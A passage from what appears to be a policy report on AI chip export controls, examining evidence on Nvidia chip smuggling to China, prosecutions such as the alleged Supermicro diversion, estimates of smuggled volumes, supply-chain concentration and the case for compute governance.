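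The rules also depend on who the buyer is and where the chip is. Since January 2026 an ordinary Chinese company may be able to buy H200s under licence, but a university on the Entity List still faces a policy of denial. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in data centres outside China without breaking American rules, provided they pass checks on the end use and against sanctions lists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls such remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers, and Congress has been considering a bill to restrict it. In this section, a smuggled chip is one physically moved into China without the licence required at the time. Reselling it inside China is not a crime there, so sellers can advertise openly.

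### Traders, tenders and online offers

The Information, a technology news site, interviewed eight smugglers for an investigation that Grunewald and Fist summarise. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a local data centre to house the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. According to Epoch AI, the size of the order triggered a mandatory Nvidia inspection. Some weeks later the chips left for China.

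Interviews like these are the best public source on how the trade works and what it costs, but they are poor evidence against any particular company because the traders speak anonymously (this broker called himself William) and may exaggerate their business. Reporters also tend to find sellers who advertise. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them.

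Chinese purchasing records name companies. On 21 October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which the United States put on the Entity List in 2001 over missile work, published a record of buying two Nvidia H200 chips from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. Reuters found the record among 26 that it reviewed, according to Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*. The record gives the buyer, seller, model, number, price and date, which is enough to enter the last sale in a supplier database. It does not show where the seller obtained the chips or whether anyone broke American law.

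The largest collection of such records comes from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announces a study of more than 3,800 purchasing records of the Chinese military (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and government from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The study also maps 374 companies behind the transactions, from large listed distributors to one-person firms that exist only to bid for a single restricted buyer.

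The records do not fully support WireScreen's title. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that they do not indicate whether controlled items ultimately reached the military. A tender is only a request, and an award shows only who won the contract. The A800 records also date from the roughly twelve months when the chip was legal to export, so some of these purchases may have broken no rule unless the buyer was restricted. The records are much better evidence of demand. One cyber unit, for example, required servers that could run a password-cracking program.

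Published research on AI models sometimes names the chips used to train them. Grunewald and Fist cite Epoch AI figures on 22 notable models that were built entirely in China by early 2025 and whose hardware is known. Only two used Chinese chips. Chinese developers therefore relied heavily on foreign chips, but these were not necessarily smuggled. DeepSeek, for example, trained its best-known early models on H800s, which Grunewald and Fist say it bought before October 2023, when such sales were still legal.

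Online offers are plentiful and less reliable. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese sites for the H100 and H200 and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on one site gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

Grunewald and Fist round this to about 100,000 H100s, but most of the total is attributed to sellers who gave no stock figure. Some listings may be fake, and two brokers may advertise the same servers, though large deals probably never appear online. Grunewald and Fist therefore treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

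### Company and trade records

C4ADS, which had used shipment records to find Pakistan's buyers, has applied similar methods to chips. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Two Hong Kong importers, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, were the main recipients. Profit New traded $8.7 million worth of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and some had suspiciously round values.

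Such records do not always show whether chips were being diverted or shipped for ordinary manufacturing. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so traders have a plausible reason to send chips there. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in all, to two Chinese companies. One route ran through a Vietnamese company called Etron to a similarly named company in Suzhou, which at least suggests that the sender knew the receiver.

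National trade statistics cover far more trade but do not identify the buyers or sellers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap of more than $3 billion "consistent with" smuggling. Differences in how the two countries record goods in transit could also explain part of the gap, and many servers contain no AI chips.

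People have misread Nvidia's sales figures in a similar way. Grunewald and Fist note that Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than the region's AI industry seemed to need, and infer that a fair share of the chips went to China. But Nvidia sorted its revenue by customers' billing addresses at the time, so the figure did not show where the chips went. In November 2025 it switched to the location of customers' headquarters, which revealed another $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to Chinese-owned customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. Some of those customers may have lawfully installed their chips outside China.

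The same article covers Aivres, a Californian server company that is not on the Entity List, although its Chinese parent group is. Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The recipients included Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. The records do not show that any restricted chip went on to China. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* calls Aivres and another company fronts, but Chinese ownership alone is not enough to support that claim.

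Serial numbers link sales to recipients much more firmly. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Aperia, a Singapore cloud company and official Nvidia partner, had bought 22 Dell servers containing H800s, and that the servers ended up with Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing. The reporters had documents submitted to the Chinese authorities and checked the serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sale, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. How the servers got from Aperia to Longteng remains unclear. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore to defrauding server suppliers.

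### What prosecutors have charged

Prosecutors can obtain emails, bank records and packing lists that researchers lack. In October 2026 they accused Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one consignment of 27 servers with H100 chips. A purchase order listed their price as about $7.6 million, and a packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

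Other countries have begun to prosecute too. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager whom they called the central figure, in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

These are all accusations, but a Texas case against a company called Hao Global ended in a plea deal. About 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China in that case. In October 2024 Hao Global paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards, each designed to connect up to eight H100s. Its representative told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States. The Wire China reports that a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and took them to New York, and that they were then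 flown to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. The court documents do not name the buyer in Shenzhen, so a database entry based on them would lack the end user, even after a plea deal.

### The Supermicro case from order to delivery

The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the scheme but states that every fact in its account should be treated as an allegation. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, and Chang was a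 fugitive when the department announced the charges.

According to prosecutors, the scheme started with Chinese customers, whose brokers worked closely with Liaw and Chang. The two men told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 and the defendants prepared false papers so that Supermicro would approve the sales.

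Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, although nobody had a licence for the sales. The defendants discussed quantities and Chinese delivery addresses in encrypted messages.

Supermicro's compliance team noticed Company-1's growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits. According to the indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang then worked to lift the holds. The indictment also says that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

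The conspirators also filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already left. They displayed some during a company audit in August 2025 and prepared them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. A surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. If the allegations are true, an inspector who only compared stickers with a list would have found nothing wrong.

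According to the Justice Department, Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment says "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China, so the alleged value of the diverted servers is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Press reports often give the full $2.5 billion. The department gives a specific figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it says at least $510 million worth went to China.

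Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive later said that the accused had deceived the company too. The charges name three people but not Company-1, the logistics firm or any Chinese customer. A researcher entering the case in a database today could record an employee of the manufacturer, a broker and a very large sum of money, but no buyer.

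### How CNAS estimated the number of chips

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates a total, to see how much the totals vary.

Their main route consists of small sellers using shell companies. The simulation multiplies the number of sellers by what each sells. For the number of sellers, they took the 70 or so from press reports and their own searches, and allowed for half or double, giving a range of 38 to 150. For sales, they assumed between 17 and 1,000 chips a month per seller. If the inputs are spread evenly around their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, each midpoint is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

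√(38 × 150) ≈ 75 sellers

√(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130 chips a month

75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year

This simple calculation already comes close to the published median. The second route adds between one and ten cloud companies in Asia, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. The simulation assigns a 95 per cent chance that the small sellers operated in 2024, with the other 5 per cent allowing for the whole framework being wrong. It assigns only a 20 per cent chance that the cloud companies operated as well.

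The weakest assumption is the number of chips each seller sells. Grunewald and Fist's own summary of press reports gives an average of about 200 a year, or 17 a month, which they use as the bottom of their range. The midpoint, 130 a month, is nearly eight times as high. At 200 chips a year each, 75 sellers would account for only 15,000 a year. Reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, which supports a higher figure, but nobody knows how common such orders were. Sales between brokers would also cause the same chips to be counted more than once. Grunewald and Fist concede that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail.

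Earlier estimates were much lower. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, found smuggling "to a limited extent" and examined how many chips buyers could obtain if they tried smuggling on a large scale. In October 2023 Grunewald and Fist gave a 50 per cent chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for 2024 is eleven times as high, mostly because of press reports of bigger deals rather than any count of chips.

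### The 2026 estimate

Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026, covering 2024 and 2025. It measures smuggled computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed divided by that of an H100. The median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. The table gives plain chip counts as restated by Epoch AI, which are easier to compare, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

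| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled to China. The first multiplies the number of sellers in China by sales per seller, as CNAS did. The second starts with known cases of diversion, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases.

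The second adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion, with 25 per cent most likely, a figure it bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For illustration, if 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent, and under 190,000 at 80 per cent. No evidence from the chip trade itself shows which rate is right.

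Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 per cent of the H100-equivalents in the known cases. The Megaspeed figure comes from a discrepancy that Bloomberg reported. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not check, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Both cases involve a large intermediary placing very large orders, which looks more like the route CNAS gave a 20 per cent chance than the one it thought dominant.

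The three estimates are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's calculation from the Chinese side uses CNAS's range for sellers in 2024 and most of its range for sales. An error in either range would affect all three estimates, just as two lists of Iraq's suppliers would have overlapped more if both had drawn on the same newspaper series.

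### Nvidia's position on diversion

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. Dell, one of Nvidia's main server partners, had stopped selling to Aperia three months earlier because of concerns about unauthorised diversion, and Singapore had already arrested Aperia's chief executive. Huang's statement might have been defensible if he meant evidence that would prove diversion in court, but it was at odds with Dell's decision.

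Nvidia has also told reporters that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", and that it insists on strict compliance from customers and partners. After Lui's arrest in October 2026, it no longer disputed that smuggling happens. It called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions.

Critics reply that Nvidia could find out much more than it does about who ends up with its chips. Grunewald and Fist argue that American law gives exporters a reason to know as little as possible about this, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but is reportedly reluctant to do so.

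The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) tested Nvidia's vetting by comparing its directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with purchasing records. At least 23 of them had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, told the publication that Nvidia should check its partners more carefully. Nvidia answered that any company may join its partner network and that members do not necessarily receive products. It added that China has more than enough domestic chips for every military use.

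The answer about membership is reasonable but incomplete. The records do not show that every contract included Nvidia products or that anyone delivered them. The claim about domestic chips is harder to reconcile with the tenders, because some asked for Nvidia chips by name. Nvidia did not tell The Wire China how it vets its partners.

The Megaspeed case is a more serious test of Nvidia's checks. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. As of November 2026, the US Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies*, and Malaysian authorities were investigating one of its subsidiaries. No court has decided whether Megaspeed diverted chips or whether Nvidia's checks failed.

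### Could anyone compile a supplier database?

The nearest thing to a public supplier database for AI chips is WireScreen's map of 374 companies. Readers have to request the full study, which Costello (2026) describes in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, and the underlying records are part of a commercial product. The map covers bidders for military and government contracts inside China, some of whom offered only uncontrolled goods, so a company's inclusion does not mean it smuggled chips. Epoch AI publishes a table of a dozen diversion cases, but it lists several suppliers under pseudonyms and one only as "College student". Epoch AI's separate database of AI chip imports estimates how many chips each country has received but does not name sellers.

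A researcher could build something better by combining these sources with court files and C4ADS's trade data. The table shows how completely each field could be filled.

| Field | Best public source | What would stay empty |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese seller | Tenders and award notices | Sellers to private companies, which need not publish tenders |
| Chinese buyer | The same | Private buyers, and military buyers whose names the records conceal |
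| Model and number | Tenders, some indictments | Chips inside servers that the record describes only by brand |
| Foreign exporter | Trade data, indictments | Firms that prosecutors do not name, such as Company-1 |
| Link from exporter to Chinese seller | Serial numbers, as in the Aperia report | Almost every case |
| Licence | Commerce Department files, which are not public | Almost every case |
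| Delivery and use | Occasional photographs, leaks or admissions | Most cases |
| What the supplier knew | Emails and messages in court files | Every case that never reaches court |

American cases identify some of the first buyers and Chinese records identify the last seller, but very little public evidence links the two. Two Chinese resellers might have bought from the same Malaysian company, and no one outside the trade could tell. Manufacturers hold some of the missing information, including serial numbers and sales files. The Commerce Department holds more, but Grunewald and Fist report that it had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and a bilateral agreement limit its investigations inside China.

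The database would also cover very little of the trade by volume. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in Chinese university and research contracts over about six months from July 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for all of 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. The 50 named shipments in C4ADS's findings came to $13.4 million over three years, less than 0.5 per cent of the unexplained gap in the Malaysian server trade. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total. The buyers it can identify are mostly public institutions that have to publish their purchases, so a private Chinese AI company that ordered thousands of chips through Malaysia would probably not appear.

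## Where the AI chip supply chain is concentrated and what can be seen there

Only a few companies take part in making AI chips, although smuggled chips are usually lost track of among resellers in Asia. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, usually to designs by Nvidia. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Server makers then build the chips into machines, which they or their distributors sell to data centres. Data centre owners may use the chips themselves or rent them out.

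### From the lithography machine to the rented chip

The table follows a chip through these stages. The manufacturing shares come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), the memory shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the data-centre shares from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The last two columns are judgements based on what companies disclose and what investigators have obtained.

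| Stage | Main firms and latest shares | What an outsider can see | What a government can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone makes the most advanced type | Machines sold each year, and each country's share of sales | Licence applications that name the factory |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% of contract manufacturing (second quarter of 2026) | Revenue, and roughly which kinds of chip produce it | Customers and quantities, if the factory is under its authority |
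| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (second quarter of 2026) | Revenue | Licence files for controlled exports |
| Chip design | Nvidia over half of AI computing power, Google about a fifth, with smaller shares for Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Quarterly revenue and an occasional unit total | Sales files, if it demands them |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro and others, with no reliable shares | Revenue and some shipment records | Orders and serial numbers, if it demands them |
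| Distribution | Hundreds of firms, with no reliable shares | Online offers, tenders and some shipment records | Customs declarations at its own border |
| Data centres and cloud rental | Five American companies over 70% of AI computing power, Google alone about 25% | Large buildings, power supplies and announcements | Permits, electricity records and, if the law requires it, the names of rental customers |

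Epoch AI estimates that Google owns AI computing power equal to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide almost 4 million of Google's 5 million, or about a fifth of the world's total. Epoch AI says Nvidia chips provide most of the world's AI computing power but gives no exact share.

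Server assembly is the first stage without good figures. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from servers it packaged itself. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold the rest. Nvidia also often stops dealing with the company that will use the chip at this stage.

### An index of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. If three firms have 80, 10 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is:

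80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600

Twenty equal-sized firms, with 5 per cent each, would score 20 × 5² = 500, and a monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The market with shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent is as concentrated as one with about 1.5 equal-sized firms.

For contract chip manufacturing, TrendForce's five largest shares give:

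72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,346

The smaller manufacturers add only about ten points, so the market is more concentrated than one split equally between two firms. High-bandwidth memory scores about 3,900. Ownership of AI computing power scores at least about 1,100, since Google has 25 per cent and the other four large American owners together have more than 45 per cent. Nobody can calculate the index for distributors because nobody knows how much each one sells.

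The result depends on how the analyst defines the market. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44 per cent in 2026, because IDC also counts the output of companies that manufacture their own designs. On that definition TSMC would contribute 1,936 points to the index instead of 5,256. A narrower definition raises the index. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for advanced chips and Samsung had the rest, which gives 8,200. The narrow definition is better for tracking AI chips, since most factories in the wider market cannot make them.

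The index is also an imperfect guide to how easy a product is to monitor. For high-bandwidth memory, it fell from about 4,760 to 3,900 in the year to mid-2026, as Samsung took business from SK Hynix. But the same three companies still made all of this memory, so a government that wanted to count the output still had to ask all three.

### The argument for monitoring computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that this concentration helps governments oversee AI. It compares computing power with data, algorithms and talent, the other main ingredients of an AI system. Anyone can easily copy data or an algorithm once it is published, and the worth of a team's talent is hard to judge. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that can do only a limited amount of work, so its owner can keep others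 from using it and an inspector can count it. Large systems also need thousands of chips in buildings that consume as much power as a town.

Sastry and colleagues argue that the concentrated supply chain strengthens all these advantages. A government that wants to know who could build the most capable systems can start with a few manufacturers and cloud companies. They also think new competitors will be slow to appear, because the machines that make advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But they warn that market shares may change and that controls encourage diversion.

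Tracking chips through their manufacturers works only if four conditions are met. Few firms must make the chips, and those firms must be able to identify each unit and its first buyer. Later transfers must remain visible, and buyers must be unable to get an adequate substitute from a firm that nobody monitors.

Concentration guarantees only that there are few makers, but this makes first buyers easier to identify, because one company's sales files cover most of the market and a single government can demand them. How useful the files are depends on who the buyers are. Nvidia told investors that its five largest customers, all big American technology companies, accounted for a little over half its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. These companies mostly install the chips in their own data centres or rent them out. The rest of the revenue came from a much more varied group,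 whose purchases grew faster that quarter. Many of Nvidia's sales go through server makers or distributors.

Google's TPUs are easier to account for because Google designs them and has kept almost all of them. But Broadcom, which handles their production, plans to sell TPUs to the AI company Anthropic.

Concentration doesn't make transfers after the first sale any more visible, because a manufacturer's records end with its own sale. MKS was one of fewer than ten makers of centrifuge gauges, yet it lost track of more than a thousand gauges that went to Iran. What happens after the sale depends on how easy the item is to move and hide, whether it needs the maker's parts and service, and whether the buyer is honest.

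ASML's products show how much these other features matter. The South Korean newspaper 세계일보's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* reports that none of its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), has ever been exported to China. The Dutch government withdrew permission in 2019 under American pressure. The machines are large and only a few chipmakers buy them, so a diversion should be hard to hide. Even so, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives in 2026 that he was concerned one might have reached China, according to TechNews' *中方手上真的有 EUV？* (2026). ASML strongly denied that one had.

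ASML's older machines are harder to track. They are available second-hand, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* mentions reports that Chinese factories have upgraded some through grey-market channels.

Concentration may encourage substitutes, because a dominant supplier's profits attract competitors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A rival whose costs were twice as high could still charge half Nvidia's price and make money. Export controls increase the incentive by giving Chinese manufacturers customers who cannot buy from the market leader. However, barriers to entry discourage competitors. Xataka's *ASML advierte* notes that the Japanese companies Canon and Nikon both tried to develop EUV machines and gave up because of the difficulty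 and cost.

### How many chips are 1 per cent?

A control that works 99 per cent of the time can still let many chips through. Huang has said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. A 1 per cent leak would be 70,000 chips, enough for several large AI data centres. By contrast, ASML sold 300 new lithography machines of all types in 2025 (ASML, 2026), so a 1 per cent leak would be three machines.

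Public figures are much too rough for an outsider to detect a leak by adding up the chips at known data centres and subtracting the total from sales. Epoch AI calculates most of its chip counts by dividing a company's revenue by an estimated price. It puts Nvidia's total revenue from Hopper chips at about $126 billion. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or about 5 million at $25,000, so a $5,000 error in the price changes the count by about 800,000.

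Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, about 460,000 fewer than Nvidia's own figure. That gap is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all AI chips smuggled to China in 2025, which was 280,000. Nvidia's figure also required some interpretation, since Huang said 6 million, counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

The model is still accurate enough for its main purpose of showing how AI computing power is growing and who has most of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of a typical 90 per cent range is about twice the bottom. Nvidia knows its shipments far more precisely, but it would need equally precise reports from owners to find out how many chips were missing.

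### Chips made in China

The most serious objection to relying on a few foreign suppliers is that China is building its own supply chain, partly with their equipment. *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026) reports a Washington research centre's finding that Chinese factories had 343 of ASML's immersion machines by early 2026. These machines use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology than EUV, but a factory can compensate by exposing each wafer several times (multiple patterning). This lets SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produce chips of the 7-nanometre generation, although the extra steps slow production and cause more defects.

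Most of these purchases did not involve smuggling, and they continued because the rules allowed them. In 2023 the Netherlands restricted the NXT:2000i and more advanced models, but 270 of the 343 machines are the NXT:1980i, which ASML could ship to China without a licence until September 2024. China bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, around 70 per cent of ASML's worldwide sales of the type. Researchers could count the machines fairly well because ASML had made them all.

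Memory is a harder obstacle for China. The Chinese company CXMT increased its share of the general market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, from 4 per cent in mid-2025 to 10 per cent a year later. Its share slipped to 9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But Counterpoint Research's figures for high-bandwidth memory include no Chinese company. TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* says equipment restrictions limit Chinese suppliers.

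Whether Chinese substitutes seem adequate depends on the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen. The New York Times put their holdings at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times the figure at the start of 2024, according to chipbriefing's *Weekly*. So China's supply was growing quickly, but the rest of the world's was growing faster. Within China, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power, judging by chip specifications, though its chips may perform less well in practice.

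This matters for monitoring even if the chips are inferior. Huawei's chips don't appear in Nvidia's sales records or American licensing files, and Epoch AI has to rely on outside analysts to estimate how many there are. As Huawei's share of the Chinese market grows, foreign suppliers' records will cover less of China's total computing power, even if those suppliers monitor their own customers closely.

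Opinions differ on whether tighter controls would speed this up. ASML chief executive Christophe Fouquet has warned that trying to strangle China could create a competitor. In October 2026 he said that Chinese customers had little reason to develop their own machines while they could still buy ASML's, and that China remained very far behind. ASML profits from those sales, so he has an interest in both statements. But independent analysts quoted in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) also thought ASML's dominance was safe unless the United States stepped in.

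There are signs that China will try to build its own EUV machines regardless of what ASML is allowed to sell. Xataka reports that Huawei has been testing a Chinese EUV machine since about March 2025. In October 2026 a Chinese company showed a prototype EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of it was domestic. A light source is one part of an EUV machine, and neither report shows that a factory can use the technology to produce chips in quantity.

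### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can also use advanced chips without importing any, by renting them in another country's data centres. Tracking the location of every chip would not reveal this, because the chips would be where they are supposed to be. Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI development takes place on rented chips, including at leading American companies. OpenAI, for example, gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

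Sastry and colleagues argue that the cloud company can monitor the customer instead. It knows how much computing power each account uses and can cut off access at any time, whereas a manufacturer loses control of a chip once it is sold. They therefore propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks must, and report very large uses to the government. A 2023 US executive order called for such checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

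Rental records would probably be better evidence than sales records, because they continue for as long as the customer uses the chips. But a front company can open a cloud account as easily as it can order a server, and a restricted developer could divide its work among several accounts. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but a customer who wants to avoid questions can go to a small provider elsewhere. Closer monitoring of what customers run would also threaten their privacy, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

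### More efficient models

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published in April 2026 by the British research institute Chatham House, argues more broadly that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint for AI is outdated. Smuggling already undermines the controls, and developers can improve their models through better algorithms and design as well as more computing power. A country may also gain more from spreading AI through its economy quickly than from having the largest model. The paper concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

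The main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data rather than access to the best chips. But DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800s, which were only slightly weaker than the chips banned at the time. Its success is therefore good evidence of what skilled engineers can do with fewer chips, but weaker evidence of what they could do without foreign chips. Chatham House also accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing power.

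More efficient methods also help the companies with the most chips, which can use them to train still larger models. Between 2010 and early 2023, the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, according to data cited by Sastry and colleagues. The computing power that a dollar could buy doubled only about every two years. Over two years, developers therefore used about sixteen times as much computing power at half the price per unit, so they spent about eight times as much. They would probably not have spent that much if better algorithms could fully replace chips.

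This is a reasonable defence of export controls as a way to slow a competitor, but it is less convincing for monitoring, because a government that wants to detect a particular capability needs to know the smallest number of chips that can produce it. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 H100s that draws more than 25 megawatts. If better methods later allowed a developer to train an equally capable model with 2,000, the cluster would need about 2.5 megawatts and would be much easier to miss. The government could lower its reporting threshold, but would then have to monitor many more ordinary users. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, but concede that some specialised models may be dangerous without needing much computing power.

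Chatham House wants governments to add other layers of control, such as limiting the computing power used for training, restricting what people can ask the most capable models to do, and verifying who uses advanced systems through the cloud. Getting around all three would be harder than buying smuggled chips. However, training limits require someone to know who has enough chips to exceed them, and cloud checks depend on the companies that own the chips. These controls would therefore still rely on concentration, but in data centres instead of chip factories.

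### Dependence on a few governments and companies

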